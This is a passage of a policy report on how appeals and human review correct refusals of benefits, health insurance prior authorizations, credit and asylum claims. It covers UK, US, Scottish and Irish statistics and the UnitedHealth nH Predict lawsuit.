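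In October 2026, 71,000 PIP reconsiderations were still outstanding, about ten weeks' work at the spring's pace, along with 88,500 for Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). DWP has also moved about 60 full-time staff onto reconsiderations of disabled children's claims, which were taking an average of 119.6 working days in January (Parallel Parliament, *Disability Living Allowance*, 2026). Any organisation that automates its refusals but not its reviews will also be limited by the number of staff available to review them.

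### The United States and Scotland

American disability claims follow a similar path. State agencies decide applications for the federal Social Security Administration. A refused applicant can ask a different examiner in the state agency to reconsider, and then request a hearing before an administrative law judge. These judges decide independently, but the Social Security Administration employs them, so even the hearing is formally an internal review.

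In the early 2020s, roughly 40% to 50% of refused American applicants asked for reconsideration. Examiners allowed about 15% of those claims, and judges allowed roughly half of the claims that reached them. The gap between desk reviews and hearings therefore exists in the United States as well as in the British department. However, the American hearing figure is a weaker guide to error than the British one. An American judge can consider changes in the applicant's condition up to the date of the hearing, so an allowance may reflect a decline since the refusal. A British tribunal must consider the claimant's circumstances at the time of the original decision.

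Scotland has replaced PIP with its own Adult Disability Payment and finished moving existing claimants across in June 2025. Its internal review, called a *redetermination*, differs from DWP's in three ways. The official makes a fresh decision instead of checking the old one. Social Security Scotland has 56 days to do this, and if it misses the deadline the claimant can go straight to the tribunal. DWP has no such deadline. A Scottish claimant whose existing award has been cut can also get payments that make up the difference while the challenge continues.

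In the benefit's first years, Social Security Scotland changed the award in roughly half of completed redeterminations, compared with 28% for DWP. The new agency may catch more mistakes by deciding each case afresh, or it may have made more mistakes in its original decisions.

### Where software comes in

Officials or judges make and review the disability decisions in all three systems. Governments have automated other benefit decisions much further, notably in Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's unemployment insurance system.

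IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that selects Universal Credit claims for officials to review. The department says staff will make all the decisions. On AI in the benefits system more broadly, a minister told Parliament in September 2026 only that teams across DWP were considering its possible impact.

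A right to human review is poorly suited to AI that selects benefit claims for checks. A claimant can contest a cut that follows a check, but being selected is not itself a refusal. If the model selects one group too often, people in that group whose claims are correct will go through the check, keep their money and have no adverse decision to contest. Appeal figures will therefore not include them.

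The Social Security Administration has long used a predictive model to find applications that are very likely to succeed and move them to the front of the queue. An examiner still decides each claim. This use is less risky because if the model misses a strong application, the applicant waits in the ordinary queue and is not refused by the model.

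## Health insurance denials

American health insurers make far more decisions than the benefit agencies do, and they automate more of the work. Most of the evidence concerns *prior authorization*, the rule that an insurer must approve certain care before the patient receives it. A doctor orders an operation or a stay in a nursing facility, and the insurer checks whether the patient needs it and whether the plan covers it. If the insurer refuses, the patient can go without the care, pay for it, or appeal. The first appeal goes to the insurer, and the doctor's office can file it for the patient.

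Software can approve a routine request within seconds, and in June 2025 a group of insurers pledged to expand such real-time approvals by 2027. Software can also predict how many days of care a patient will need, and so suggest when the insurer should stop paying. Insurers may also use software to deny claims in bulk. A lawsuit alleges that Cigna's system let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) by Wendell Potter, a critic of the industry.

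Published appeal figures don't separate denials that began with software from those that began with a nurse or doctor, so they can't show how readily reviewers overrule software. The figures for disability benefits have the same limitation. A bill in Congress would make some insurers report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI.

### Medicare Advantage in 2024

The fullest counts come from Medicare Advantage, where 99% of members need prior authorization for at least some services. Its insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. They denied 4.1 million, or 7.7%. About a quarter of these were partial denials, such as approving 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions. Patients or their doctors appealed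 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

Multiplying the two rates (0.115 × 0.807) shows that insurers reversed about 9% of all denials, or roughly 380,000. They upheld about 90,000 on appeal, and nobody appealed the other 3.6 million.

The request rate is lower than for Personal Independence Payment, where at least 20% of people with an adverse decision asked for a reconsideration. This is surprising because a doctor's office knows the system and can do the paperwork. Some doctors may order a different treatment or submit a new request instead, and some partial denials may not be worth disputing.

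The share of denials that were appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.7% in 2023, then barely moved in 2024. The reversal rate hardly changed, going from 82% in 2019 to 80.7% in 2024. It should have dropped more if the people who already appealed had the best cases, because the additional appeals would have been weaker. For every 100 denials, there were four more appeals and about three more reversals in 2024 than in 2019. This suggests that many denials that could be reversed still go unappealed, although insurers may also have made more mistakes in 2024 than in 2019.

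In 2019, insurers reversed about 6% of denials (0.075 × 0.82), while the government audit described earlier found that 13% of a random sample of denied requests from that June met the coverage rules. By this rough estimate, appeals would have fixed fewer than half of the mistaken denials even if every reversal corrected one. The share was probably lower, because some reversals relied on documents the insurer did not have when it first decided.

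### The 2025 figures and the gaps between insurers

In 2026 a federal rule required insurers in several public programmes to post their previous year's prior authorization figures online. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (KFF, 2026) collects the figures for the largest insurers. On average, these insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans that states pay to cover people on low incomes), and 43% in the federal marketplace, where people buy their own insurance under the Affordable Care Act.

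The apparent fall in the share of appealed Medicare Advantage denials that insurers reversed, from 80.7% in 2024 to 67% in 2025, may come from differences in how the figures were calculated. The 2024 figure covers the whole programme, while the 2025 figure covers six insurers with 69% of its members and leaves out urgent requests. KFF also weighted the 2025 percentages by membership, because insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals. Suppose two insurers have equal membership. One reverses 90% of 9,000 appealed denials and the other reverses 40% of 1,000. Together they reverse 85%, but the average weighted by membership is 65%. The change in weighting alone could therefore produce a drop as large as the apparent one.

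Without the number of appeals, nobody can work out a request rate for 2025 either. A rule proposed in 2026 would make insurers publish the counts.

Among the six Medicare Advantage insurers, Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials in 2025 and Kaiser Permanente 40%. This doesn't show which company makes better initial decisions, because Centene's higher rate could come from more careless denials or more generous review of appeals. Kaiser also generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may know better what it will approve and be less inclined to contest its denials.

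In 2024, people appealed 1.6% of Kaiser's denials and 19.9% of those by CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. Kaiser reversed 51% of its appealed denials, the lowest share of any large insurer. So out of every 1,000 denials, Kaiser reversed about 8 and CVS at least 100. Most of that gap comes from the difference in appeal rates.

The same company can also reverse appealed denials at different rates in different programmes. Centene overturned 54% of them in the marketplace and no more than 48% in Medicaid. The programmes differ in their patients and services, and in their rules on what happens when an insurer upholds its own denial.

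### Automatic forwarding to an independent reviewer

If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an outside body called the Independent Review Entity. Medicaid and marketplace plans have no such automatic step.

The inspector general of the US health department suggested in *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023) that insurers review appeals more carefully when they know an outsider will check the ones they reject. In 2019 Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 82% of appealed denials, while the Medicaid insurers in the study reversed 36%. The independent reviewer then overturned only 9% of the Medicare Advantage cases it received.

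Insurers reversed 820 of every 1,000 appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, and the independent reviewer reversed roughly another 16. In Medicaid, insurers reversed 360 of every 1,000 and upheld the other 640. Patients took only 2% of the upheld denials to a state hearing. These hearings overturned 38% of the denials they decided, or about five of the original 1,000. Fourteen of the 37 states studied also offered an outside medical review, but patients had to request it and did so for only 5% of upheld denials. The reviewers overturned 46% of those.

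Automatic forwarding would probably help Medicaid patients even if it did not change how insurers behave. If an outside reviewer examined all 640 upheld denials and overturned 9%, about 58 more denials would be reversed, roughly ten times as many as the hearings reverse. The inspector general recommended that the federal government require automatic review in Medicaid. The federal agency responsible, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), did not say whether it agreed.

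The evidence that forwarding makes insurers more careful is weaker. CMS also audits a sample of Medicare Advantage denials every year, which most states did not regularly do for Medicaid, so the audits might explain part of the difference. UnitedHealth overturned 81% of appealed Medicaid denials in 2025 without automatic outside review. Within Medicare Advantage, where forwarding always applies, the reversal rate varies greatly with the kind of care.

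Insurers may also approve care on appeal to protect their ratings. KFF raises this possibility in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), since a reversal by the independent reviewer hurts a plan's star rating, its official quality score. Because few people appeal, an insurer could give in to those who do and keep denying care freely. The independent reviewer's 9% fits either explanation, because careful insurers and those that give in easily would both send it mostly weak cases. Telling the two apart would require checking whether the denials that insurers reversed were correct under the coverage rules.

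Under either account, forwarding helps only people who have already appealed once. In 2024, 88.5% of denials never got that far.

### Care after a hospital stay

In June 2026, the inspector general published two reports on requests made to 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024 for patients who needed further care after leaving hospital. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals, the latter of which treat patients with several serious conditions. The table combines the reports' results with KFF's summary, and the fourth row is the product of the two rows above it.

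| | Skilled nursing | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Denials appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Appealed denials overturned | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| All denials overturned | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| Average payment per stay in traditional Medicare, 2023 | $16,000 | $24,000 | $43,000 |

People appealed more often when the care was more expensive, but those appeals succeeded less often. Perhaps more of them were weak, or insurers fought harder over expensive care. The higher appeal rate nearly offsets the lower success rate, so the share of all denials overturned varies far less than the share of appeals that succeed.

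If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17% of the nursing facility denials were wrong. The appeal figures give no useful upper limit on that share, because a reviewer who reverses almost every denial isn't separating good ones from bad ones. The trade news outlet Becker's reported in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* that UnitedHealth, the largest insurer, overturned 99.7% of its appealed nursing facility denials, so these denials effectively stood only if nobody appealed.

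Patients who appealed a nursing facility denial typically waited six days for an answer, and 17% waited ten days or more, according to *ICYMI* by AHCA/NCAL, which represents nursing homes. Many had to wait in hospital, and many Medicare Advantage plans charge members for each day there.

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, argued that reversal rates are high partly because doctors' offices often add information on appeal that they left out of the first request, Becker's reported in *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*. If so, the first decision could have been right given the file the insurer had, and the 17% minimum would be too high. AHIP also noted that some denials have administrative causes, such as a provider outside the plan's network.

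Missing paperwork probably explains many reversals, but it doesn't fully excuse the insurers. They could ask for a missing document before refusing, and some states found that Medicaid insurers had failed to do so. Missing paperwork also can't explain the 13% of denials in the 2019 audit where the request met the coverage rules. It doesn't easily explain why some insurers reversed 14% of appealed rehabilitation denials and others 86%, unless their forms or requests for documents differ a great deal. Counts of reversals by reason would help settle the argument, but the 2025 reporting rules did not require them.

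The industry also points out that the inspector general's data are from 2024. The Better Medicare Alliance (2026), which advocates for Medicare Advantage, reports that insurers have since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations, including more than 15% of those in the programme. The change will prevent few wrong denials if insurers dropped the requirement mainly for care they nearly always approve.

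### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, a contractor that processed half of the nursing facility requests in the inspector general's study. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that people appealed. The company also makes nH Predict, software that compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient will need.

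Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and others sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the nH Predict software instead of doctors' judgement to deny care. Potter writes that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the software's predictions, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Staff with such a target have little freedom to disagree with the prediction.

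The complaint over nH Predict alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. News reports often call this a "90% error rate", but the figure covers only denials that patients appealed. At those rates, 20 out of 10,000 patients would appeal and 18 would win, which doesn't show how many of the other 9,980 should have kept their cover.

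UnitedHealth's health services arm, Optum, says that naviHealth does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. In a statement that Becker's quoted in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, Optum describes the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need. The court has not yet decided who is right. The dispute resembles the European one over whether a decision was "solely automated", but the American case depends on UnitedHealth's promise to members, in its plan documents, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed those based on that promise to proceed.

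In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its makers designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also covers the company's internal oversight of the tool and staff incentives, but not the source code or underlying data. It cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth adopted both at the same time, the increase doesn't show how much the software contributed.

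The inspector general's figures can't settle this either. According to evidence the court accepted, naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation facilities or long-term care hospitals. The nursing facility figures cover requests for admission, but the lawsuit is mostly about insurers ending payment during a stay.

The plaintiffs want compensation partly because they say they overpaid for insurance that promised decisions by clinicians (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). If that argument succeeds, members might recover money without showing that their own denials were wrong. In September, the court let UnitedHealth add a defence that members cannot challenge premiums filed with a regulator.

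A trial is at least a year away. In May the court set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for asking to proceed as a class action, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may have changed, since the court extended one deadline on 1 September and asked both sides to propose changes to the others.

### AI in traditional Medicare

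Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, requires prior authorization for few services. In January 2026 CMS began a pilot called WISeR that extends this requirement to more services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and tests AI and other technology for handling the requests. The added services include skin substitutes for chronic wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some treatments for orthopaedic pain.

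Traditional Medicare's earlier prior authorization scheme provides a baseline for appeals under WISeR. In 2022 Medicare denied about 72,000 requests under that scheme. Patients or providers appealed 6.4% of the denials, and reviewers overturned 28.7% of those, or fewer than 2% of all denials, at the first level of appeal. The appeal rate varied from 1.5% for certain medical equipment to 19.6% for ambulance transport, so a fair comparison would have to look at each WISeR service separately.

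## Credit decisions and credit reports

A person who has been refused a loan can object to the data in their credit file, the score calculated from it, or the lender's decision. Different organisations often control these. In the United States, three nationwide bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) keep the files, banks and debt collectors supply most of the data, specialist firms design many of the scores, and the lender decides. A borrower may therefore get the file corrected and still have no loan, or persuade the lender but still have errors in the file that the next lender will see.

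Most of the figures on credit concern disputes about data or reviews of small-business loans, even though credit should offer some of the best evidence on human review of automated decisions. Lenders' software decides many applications for cards and personal loans without anyone reading them, while people usually judge larger business loans.

### What American law provides

An American lender that refuses credit must normally tell the applicant within 30 days, and must either give the main reasons or explain how to get them. If the lender used a credit report, it must also name the bureau that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors in it.

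Federal law gives no general right to have a person reconsider a loan decision. Some card issuers voluntarily reconsider an application if the applicant phones. Colorado's new law, described earlier, covers lending and will require human review from January 2027 where it is commercially reasonable.

The credit score is the hardest of the three to contest. Applicants can learn the number and the main factors that lowered it, but they can dispute only the information in the file, not how much the formula lowers the score for an accurate entry.

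### How a bureau handles a dispute

Suppose a man's credit report shows an unpaid $900 phone bill that belongs to someone with a similar name.

1. He writes to the bureau or uses its website, explains the mistake and attaches a copy of his identity card. The bureau usually has 30 days to investigate, or 45 in some cases. It can reject a dispute as frivolous, for instance if he doesn't say what is wrong.
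2. The bureau checks whether it can settle the matter itself. It may find that it has mixed up two people's files.
3. Otherwise, it must notify the company that supplied the entry within five business days. It does this through a shared system called e-OSCAR, which reduces his explanation to one or two standard codes, such as the code for "not his/hers". The bureau can add a short note and, since 2013, images of his documents.
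4. The debt collector compares the entry with its own records and replies that the entry is correct, needs changing or should go.
5. The bureau updates the file and tells him the result. It must delete or correct anything that nobody can verify. If the entry stays, he can add a short statement to his file or sue.

The fourth step is the weak point. If the collector bought the debt with the wrong man's details attached, its records will match the entry, and a clerk or program that only compares the two will confirm the mistake. Someone who looked at the identity card could catch it.

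The man's original loan application stays closed. He can ask the bureau to send the corrected report to lenders that recently received the old one, but they don't have to reconsider their decisions.

The volume of disputes leaves little time for each one. In 2011 consumers contacted the three credit bureaus with disputes about 8 million times, according to a 2012 report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator. The bureaus settled about 15% of disputes themselves and passed on the rest. By January 2025 Equifax alone was handling roughly 750,000 disputes a month. The CFPB fined it $15 million that January for failings that included ignoring evidence consumers sent. The bureaus don't regularly publish how many disputes lead to a correction, so outsiders can't track the reversal rate from year to year.

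### How often credit files are wrong

The best evidence on errors in credit reports comes from an old Federal Trade Commission study, published in 2012. The agency recruited 1,001 people, helped them read their reports from all three bureaus, and had them dispute anything that looked wrong and might matter to a lender. About 26% found at least one such error. After the disputes, 21% of all participants had a report changed and 13% saw a score change. For 5%, the score rose enough to put them in a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

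The researchers studied people who had not already decided to complain, which avoids the main selection effect in dispute figures. But they still relied on the bureaus' own process to confirm errors. The error rate would look too low if collectors confirmed false debts and too high if they failed to reply. In a follow-up published in 2015, nearly 70% of the 121 people with unresolved disputes still believed their report was wrong.

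An industry-funded study from 2011 found far fewer serious errors. Disputes led to a better risk category for only about 0.5% of the reports it examined. Even if each person's three reports had separate errors, that would be about 1.5% of people, well below the commission's 5%. More recent surveys by Consumer Reports, a consumer group, found higher rates of apparent errors, with 44% of participants reporting at least one in 2024. But participants volunteered, and many of the mistakes were minor, such as an old address.

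About four in five people who filed a dispute in the commission's study got some change to a credit report. Reviewing data is easier than reviewing a judgement, because a question such as whether a debt belongs to someone has a definite answer. But the study's participants had help finding the errors, and most people have to find them alone.

### Europe's right to review the loan itself

European borrowers can correct their data too, and many can also ask a human to reconsider the decision. Since the SCHUFA ruling, they can sometimes contest the score directly with the agency that calculated it. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a credit agency actually applied to their data. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month.

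The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive goes further. From 20 November 2026, if the check on a consumer's finances involved automated processing, the consumer can ask the lender to explain its assessment, hear their side and review the decision. A lender therefore can't avoid the duty by having an employee confirm the software's answer. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages, and it is too new for there to be evidence of how well it works.

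No European lender or credit bureau appears to have published a count of requests for human review since the SCHUFA ruling.

One case shows how limited outside checks can be. The Complaints Commissioner (2024), who handles complaints about Britain's financial regulators, describes an applicant who blamed a credit card refusal on "bots" that were "not fit for purpose". The Financial Ombudsman Service had already rejected the complaint. It found that the bank had assessed the application fairly and was entitled to refuse someone who did not meet its lending criteria, which would not have helped the applicant if the criteria themselves were the problem.

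### Britain's appeals scheme for small firms

The fullest counts of reviewed loan refusals come from a British scheme for small businesses. In 2011 the main banks agreed to let any firm with a turnover of up to £25 million appeal against a refusal, normally within 30 days. The bank's senior underwriters or risk staff who had no part in the first decision reconsider the application. An independent reviewer, Russel Griggs, audited the process but did not decide appeals.

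The banks received 735,000 applications in the year to March 2013 and refused 102,900 of them, according to RBS's *Bank lending returns to normal says independent appeals reviewer* (2013), a summary of Griggs's annual report. Firms appealed 3,311 of the refusals (about 3%), and the banks reversed 1,297 of those (39%), or just under 1.3% of all refusals. Disabled claimants in Britain asked for a reconsideration at least six times as often as these firms appealed.

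Griggs (2013), in *Leave to appeal*, defined a reversal as a lending agreement that satisfied both sides, even if the firm did not get what it first asked for, so a reversal did not necessarily mean that the bank had been wrong. In most of the reversed cases, the final loan differed greatly from the original request. Griggs told Nicholson (2014), in *Loosening the purse strings*, that over 90% of successful appeals involved better information from the borrower. If so, fewer than 4% of all appeals succeeded on the information the bank already had.

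Commentators drew opposite conclusions from the share of refusals reversed on appeal. A Treasury minister wrote that reversing 40% of them "shows that the process works". An MP replied, in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2014), that in another system such a figure would suggest something was wrong with the first decisions. That spring, 254 of 965 appeals led to reversals. Prosser (2014), in *The banks are still not following their own guidelines for lending*, concluded from this that banks had wrongly refused more than a quarter of all rejected applicants, but the figure covers only the few who appealed.

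Griggs's team also looked at some refusals that nobody had appealed, and Griggs was satisfied that at most a tiny percentage of those firms could have appealed successfully. But the interview gives no sample size or error rate. And if successful appeals usually depended on information missing from the file, an auditor reading the file could not have spotted most of the firms that would have won.

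### Why the reversal rate fell

The British reversal rate halved within about three years.

| Period | Appeals | Reversal rate | Reversals (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to March 2012 | 2,177 | 39.5% | 860 |
| Year to March 2013 | 3,311 | 39% | 1,300 |
| First nine months of 2014–15 | 2,810 | 20.8% | 580 |

The last row comes from City AM's *Banks treat small firms better as fewer loan rejections overturned*, which reports Griggs's view that banks were assessing applications more thoroughly and explaining refusals better. Some refused firms then reapplied successfully without appealing.

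Another possible reason is that growing awareness attracted weaker appeals. That would lower the reversal rate, but it would not reduce the *number* of reversals, which fell from about 1,300 a year to a pace of roughly 780. Either fewer appeals had merit or the bank reviewers had become stricter. By February 2014, Griggs had not disagreed with any appeal decision he audited, which is some evidence that the reviewers had not become stricter, though much of the fall came later.

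The scheme's headline figures don't separate refusals based on a score from those made by a person. Many must have been based on a score, because credit scores accounted for more than half of refused applications under £25,000, according to TaxAssist's *Banks judging SMEs "harshly" during lending appeals*. The 254 reversals that Prosser describes released about £5 million, or about £20,000 each. Griggs complained that banks often judged the owner's personal credit record before looking at the business, especially with start-ups. A human reviewer could help such a firm by considering its order book or accounts, without finding an error in the score itself.

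These figures are all more than a decade old. In early 2026, Lloyds Bank's *Lending appeals* page still offered firms an appeal within 30 days, but there appear to be no recent public counts for the scheme. Ipsos' *SME Finance Monitor Q4 2025 Report* (2026) found that lenders declined 36% of small firms' applications in the 18 months to the end of 2025, and that a quarter of those declined said they got no reason. The survey relies on firms' own accounts, so its 36% isn't directly comparable with the 14% that banks recorded in 2012–13.

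### Ireland and Massachusetts

Ireland and Massachusetts both send appeals against lending decisions to a body outside the bank. Ireland's Credit Review, set up in 2010, examines whether a business could support the loan and recommends what the bank should do. The bank can reject the recommendation but must explain why. Between 2010 and the end of 2024, the service received 1,425 applications, completed 1,014 reviews and decided in favour of 597 borrowers, according to the Irish Department of Finance's *Minister Donohoe welcomes Credit Review’s Market Commentary Report*. Some of those 597 got only a promise that the bank would reassess them later if they met agreed targets. Most of the cases decided in the borrower's favour ended in approved credit.

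The Massachusetts board, which dates from the early 1990s, serves firms with annual revenue of up to $1 million. It asks only whether the lender refused the loan on an unreasonable basis, and it can't order a loan either. Two firms applied in the year to June 2025 and the board upheld both refusals, according to the Massachusetts Division of Banks' *Small Business Loan Review Boards Annual Report* (2025). It had upheld all six the year before. The law originally provided for four regional boards, but demand has fallen so far that one now handles all the applications. Separate mortgage boards hear from people who believe a lender refused them because of the property's location.

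| | Britain, 2012–13 | Ireland, 2010–24 | Massachusetts, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Another team at the bank | Outside service | Outside board |
| Requests per year | 3,311 | About 100 | 4 |
| Completed reviews in the borrower's favour | 39% | 59% | None of 8 |

The difference in the reviewers' tasks probably explains much of the gap in outcomes. The Irish service looks for a loan that would work, while the Massachusetts board considers whether any reasonable lender would have refused. A lender's reviewer who applied the board's test would rarely find fault with a refusal based on a score, because a refusal that follows a consistent formula usually looks reasonable.

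Ireland gave its credit review service a new legal basis on 1 July 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *Credit Review Act 2026 Commenced* (2026) explains that the service covers credit from €1,000 to €3 million and charges borrowers a fee that depends on the amount. The finance minister can later extend the service to regulated lenders that aren't banks.

### Why so few borrowers ask

Irish figures suggest a request rate about as low as Britain's. In 2023, 18% of small and medium-sized firms applied for bank credit and banks refused 11% of those, according to the Department of Finance's *Minister McGrath publishes SME Credit Demand Survey 2023*. That is about 2% of all such firms. On a cautious estimate of 200,000 such firms in Ireland, banks would have refused about 4,000, compared with roughly 100 applications to Credit Review in an average year.

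Few refused firms appeal, partly because some do not know they can. In early 2013 only 13% of small British firms knew about the appeals process. If refused firms were no more likely to know than other firms, about a quarter of those that knew appealed, which is close to the rate for disability benefits. If every refused firm knew, only 3% appealed. The true rate among firms that knew must be between the two, because a firm that has just been refused has more reason to learn about appeals than one that never borrows.

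In 2023, a third of refused firms surveyed in Ireland recalled being told about the bank's internal review, and half said nobody had told them about Credit Review. The samples in such surveys can be tiny. The 2021 survey by B&A (2022) included only 31 refused firms, of which 42% recalled hearing about internal review and 24% about Credit Review. ISME, a trade association, reported in its *Quarterly Bank Watch Report Q4’25* (2026) that awareness of the banks' appeals among the firms it surveyed fell from 64% to 29% in a single quarter. Real awareness can't have changed that fast, and the survey had only 40 respondents.

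Massachusetts provides the best evidence that ignorance of the right to appeal doesn't fully explain why so few businesses use it. Lenders there must include notice of the right with every small-business refusal, yet only two firms applied in a year. Some lenders may omit the notice, and some owners may not read it. But those who read it learn that the board may take up to 60 days and can't force the lender to make the loan. Many owners would therefore sensibly decide not to apply.

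Low stakes seem to be a less important reason why firms don't appeal. The average successful Irish appeal released about €140,000, several times the British figure, yet Irish firms don't appear to have appealed more often than British firms.

The remaining explanation is that refused borrowers try another lender, which a benefits claimant cannot do. This is plausible but hard to prove. Ipsos found that 65% of applications to a new provider succeeded, compared with 43% of those to the firm's main bank, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. In Ireland, non-bank lenders supplied an estimated 34% of new lending to small and medium-sized firms in 2023. The Treasury minister Rigby (2025), in *Small Businesses*, told Parliament that Britain has an official scheme to match refused firms with other lenders. Measuring how many borrowers benefit from trying another lender would require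 following the firms that don't appeal and seeing what they end up paying.

Automation may lead to more refusals that a conversation could have prevented. Credit Review found that banks' automated processing had cut firms off from advisers who used to explain what an application needed, and that refusal letters were often too generic to help. A firm refused because a document was missing might do just as well applying to another lender that asks for it. A person whose credit file shows someone else's debt has less to gain from trying another lender, because other lenders may see the same entry.

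## Visas, asylum and removal

Most asylum seekers appeal if Britain refuses them. They can rarely start again in another country, and may face removal if the refusal stands. Hardly any firms appeal when a bank refuses their application, which they can take to another bank.

As with disability benefits, people make nearly all the refusals described below, although software sorts many of the applications first.

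### From a full appeal to a fresh application

In Britain, the right to contest an immigration refusal depends on what the person applied for.

| What the Home Office refused | Main way to contest it | Who looks again |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum or a human rights claim | Full appeal | A tribunal judge, who can hear new evidence |
| Status under the EU Settlement Scheme, for EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit | Full appeal | A tribunal judge |
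| Most work and study visas | Administrative review | Another Home Office official, who looks for casework errors |
| A visit visa | Judicial review, if the court gives permission | A judge, who considers only whether the decision was lawful |
| An electronic travel authorisation, for visitors who don't need a visa | Applying for a visa | An official, who decides a new application |

The right of appeal has exceptions. If the Home Office certifies an asylum claim as clearly unfounded, for instance, the claimant can challenge the refusal only through judicial review.

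Few judicial reviews reach a full hearing. From April to June 2026, judges considered about 1,200 immigration applications for permission to seek judicial review and granted 14% at that first stage, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*. They decided 34 cases at a full hearing and found for the applicant in 16 of them (47%). The Home Office sometimes agrees to reconsider a decision before the hearing, so more people than that may have benefited.

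Canada and the United States also give some visa applicants little recourse. Canada offers no appeal against a visitor visa refusal, and the applicant needs the Federal Court's permission to challenge it. American courts generally won't review a consular officer's refusal of a visa, so the applicant can only apply again. People the government wants to deport from inside the United States normally get a hearing before an immigration judge and can then appeal, but a fast-track procedure called expedited removal skips both steps. Law360's *Split DC Circ. Clears Expansion Of Expedited Removals* reports that a divided appeals court has let the government expand this procedure. A government can therefore reduce appeals without changing the appeal rules, by moving people into a procedure that has no appeal.

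### Asylum appeals in Britain

The Home Office refused asylum to 75,354 people in the year to September 2025, and the tribunal received 57,184 asylum appeals, according to Free Movement, a website on immigration law. Dividing appeals by refusals gives a request rate of 76%, but one appeal can cover a whole family. About 80,000 asylum appeals were open around the end of 2025, involving roughly 105,000 people, according to Right to Remain's *What we know so far about the new 24-week timetable*. At that ratio, the 57,184 appeals would cover about 75,000 people, almost as many as the Home Office refused.

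The true appeal rate is probably between 75% and nearly 100%. According to Migration Observatory's *The UK's asylum backlog* (2023), some of the appeals concerned refusals from the previous year, and some came from people who had received another form of permission to stay instead of asylum. Even the lower figure is far above the request rate for disability benefits, which is at most 43%. Appealing generally protects a person from removal until the tribunal decides, so even people with weak cases have a reason to appeal.

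Judges allowed 39.5% of the asylum appeals they decided in 2025, according to AIDA's *Overview of statistical practice*, and 39% in April to June 2026. ECRE's *AIDA Country Report on the United Kingdom* found that appeals withdrawn before a judge decided them rose from 17% of completed asylum appeals in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the last. In the vast majority of these, the Home Office had withdrawn its refusal. It then makes a new decision, which may be another refusal.

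The reversal rate depends heavily on what happens after a withdrawal. From July to September 2025, judges decided 49% of the asylum appeals that ended and allowed 39% of those, while another 37% were withdrawn, according to Thoughts on Immigration's *A quick one from me on the stats*. The share of completed appeals that succeeded could be anywhere from about 19% (0.49 × 0.39), if every withdrawal led to another refusal, to 56%, if every withdrawal led to a grant of asylum. The government doesn't publish the reasons for withdrawals, so outsiders can't narrow that range much.

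These figures are still a better guide to refusals in general than most appeal figures, because nearly everyone who is refused appeals, which leaves little room for a selection effect. The Home Office's quality checks failed only 6% of asylum decisions, a result that Thoughts on Immigration describes as unrealistically generous. Part of the gap between the checks and the appeal figures may arise because an internal checker reads the file, while a judge hears the person and considers conditions in their country at the date of the hearing, often more than a year after the refusal.

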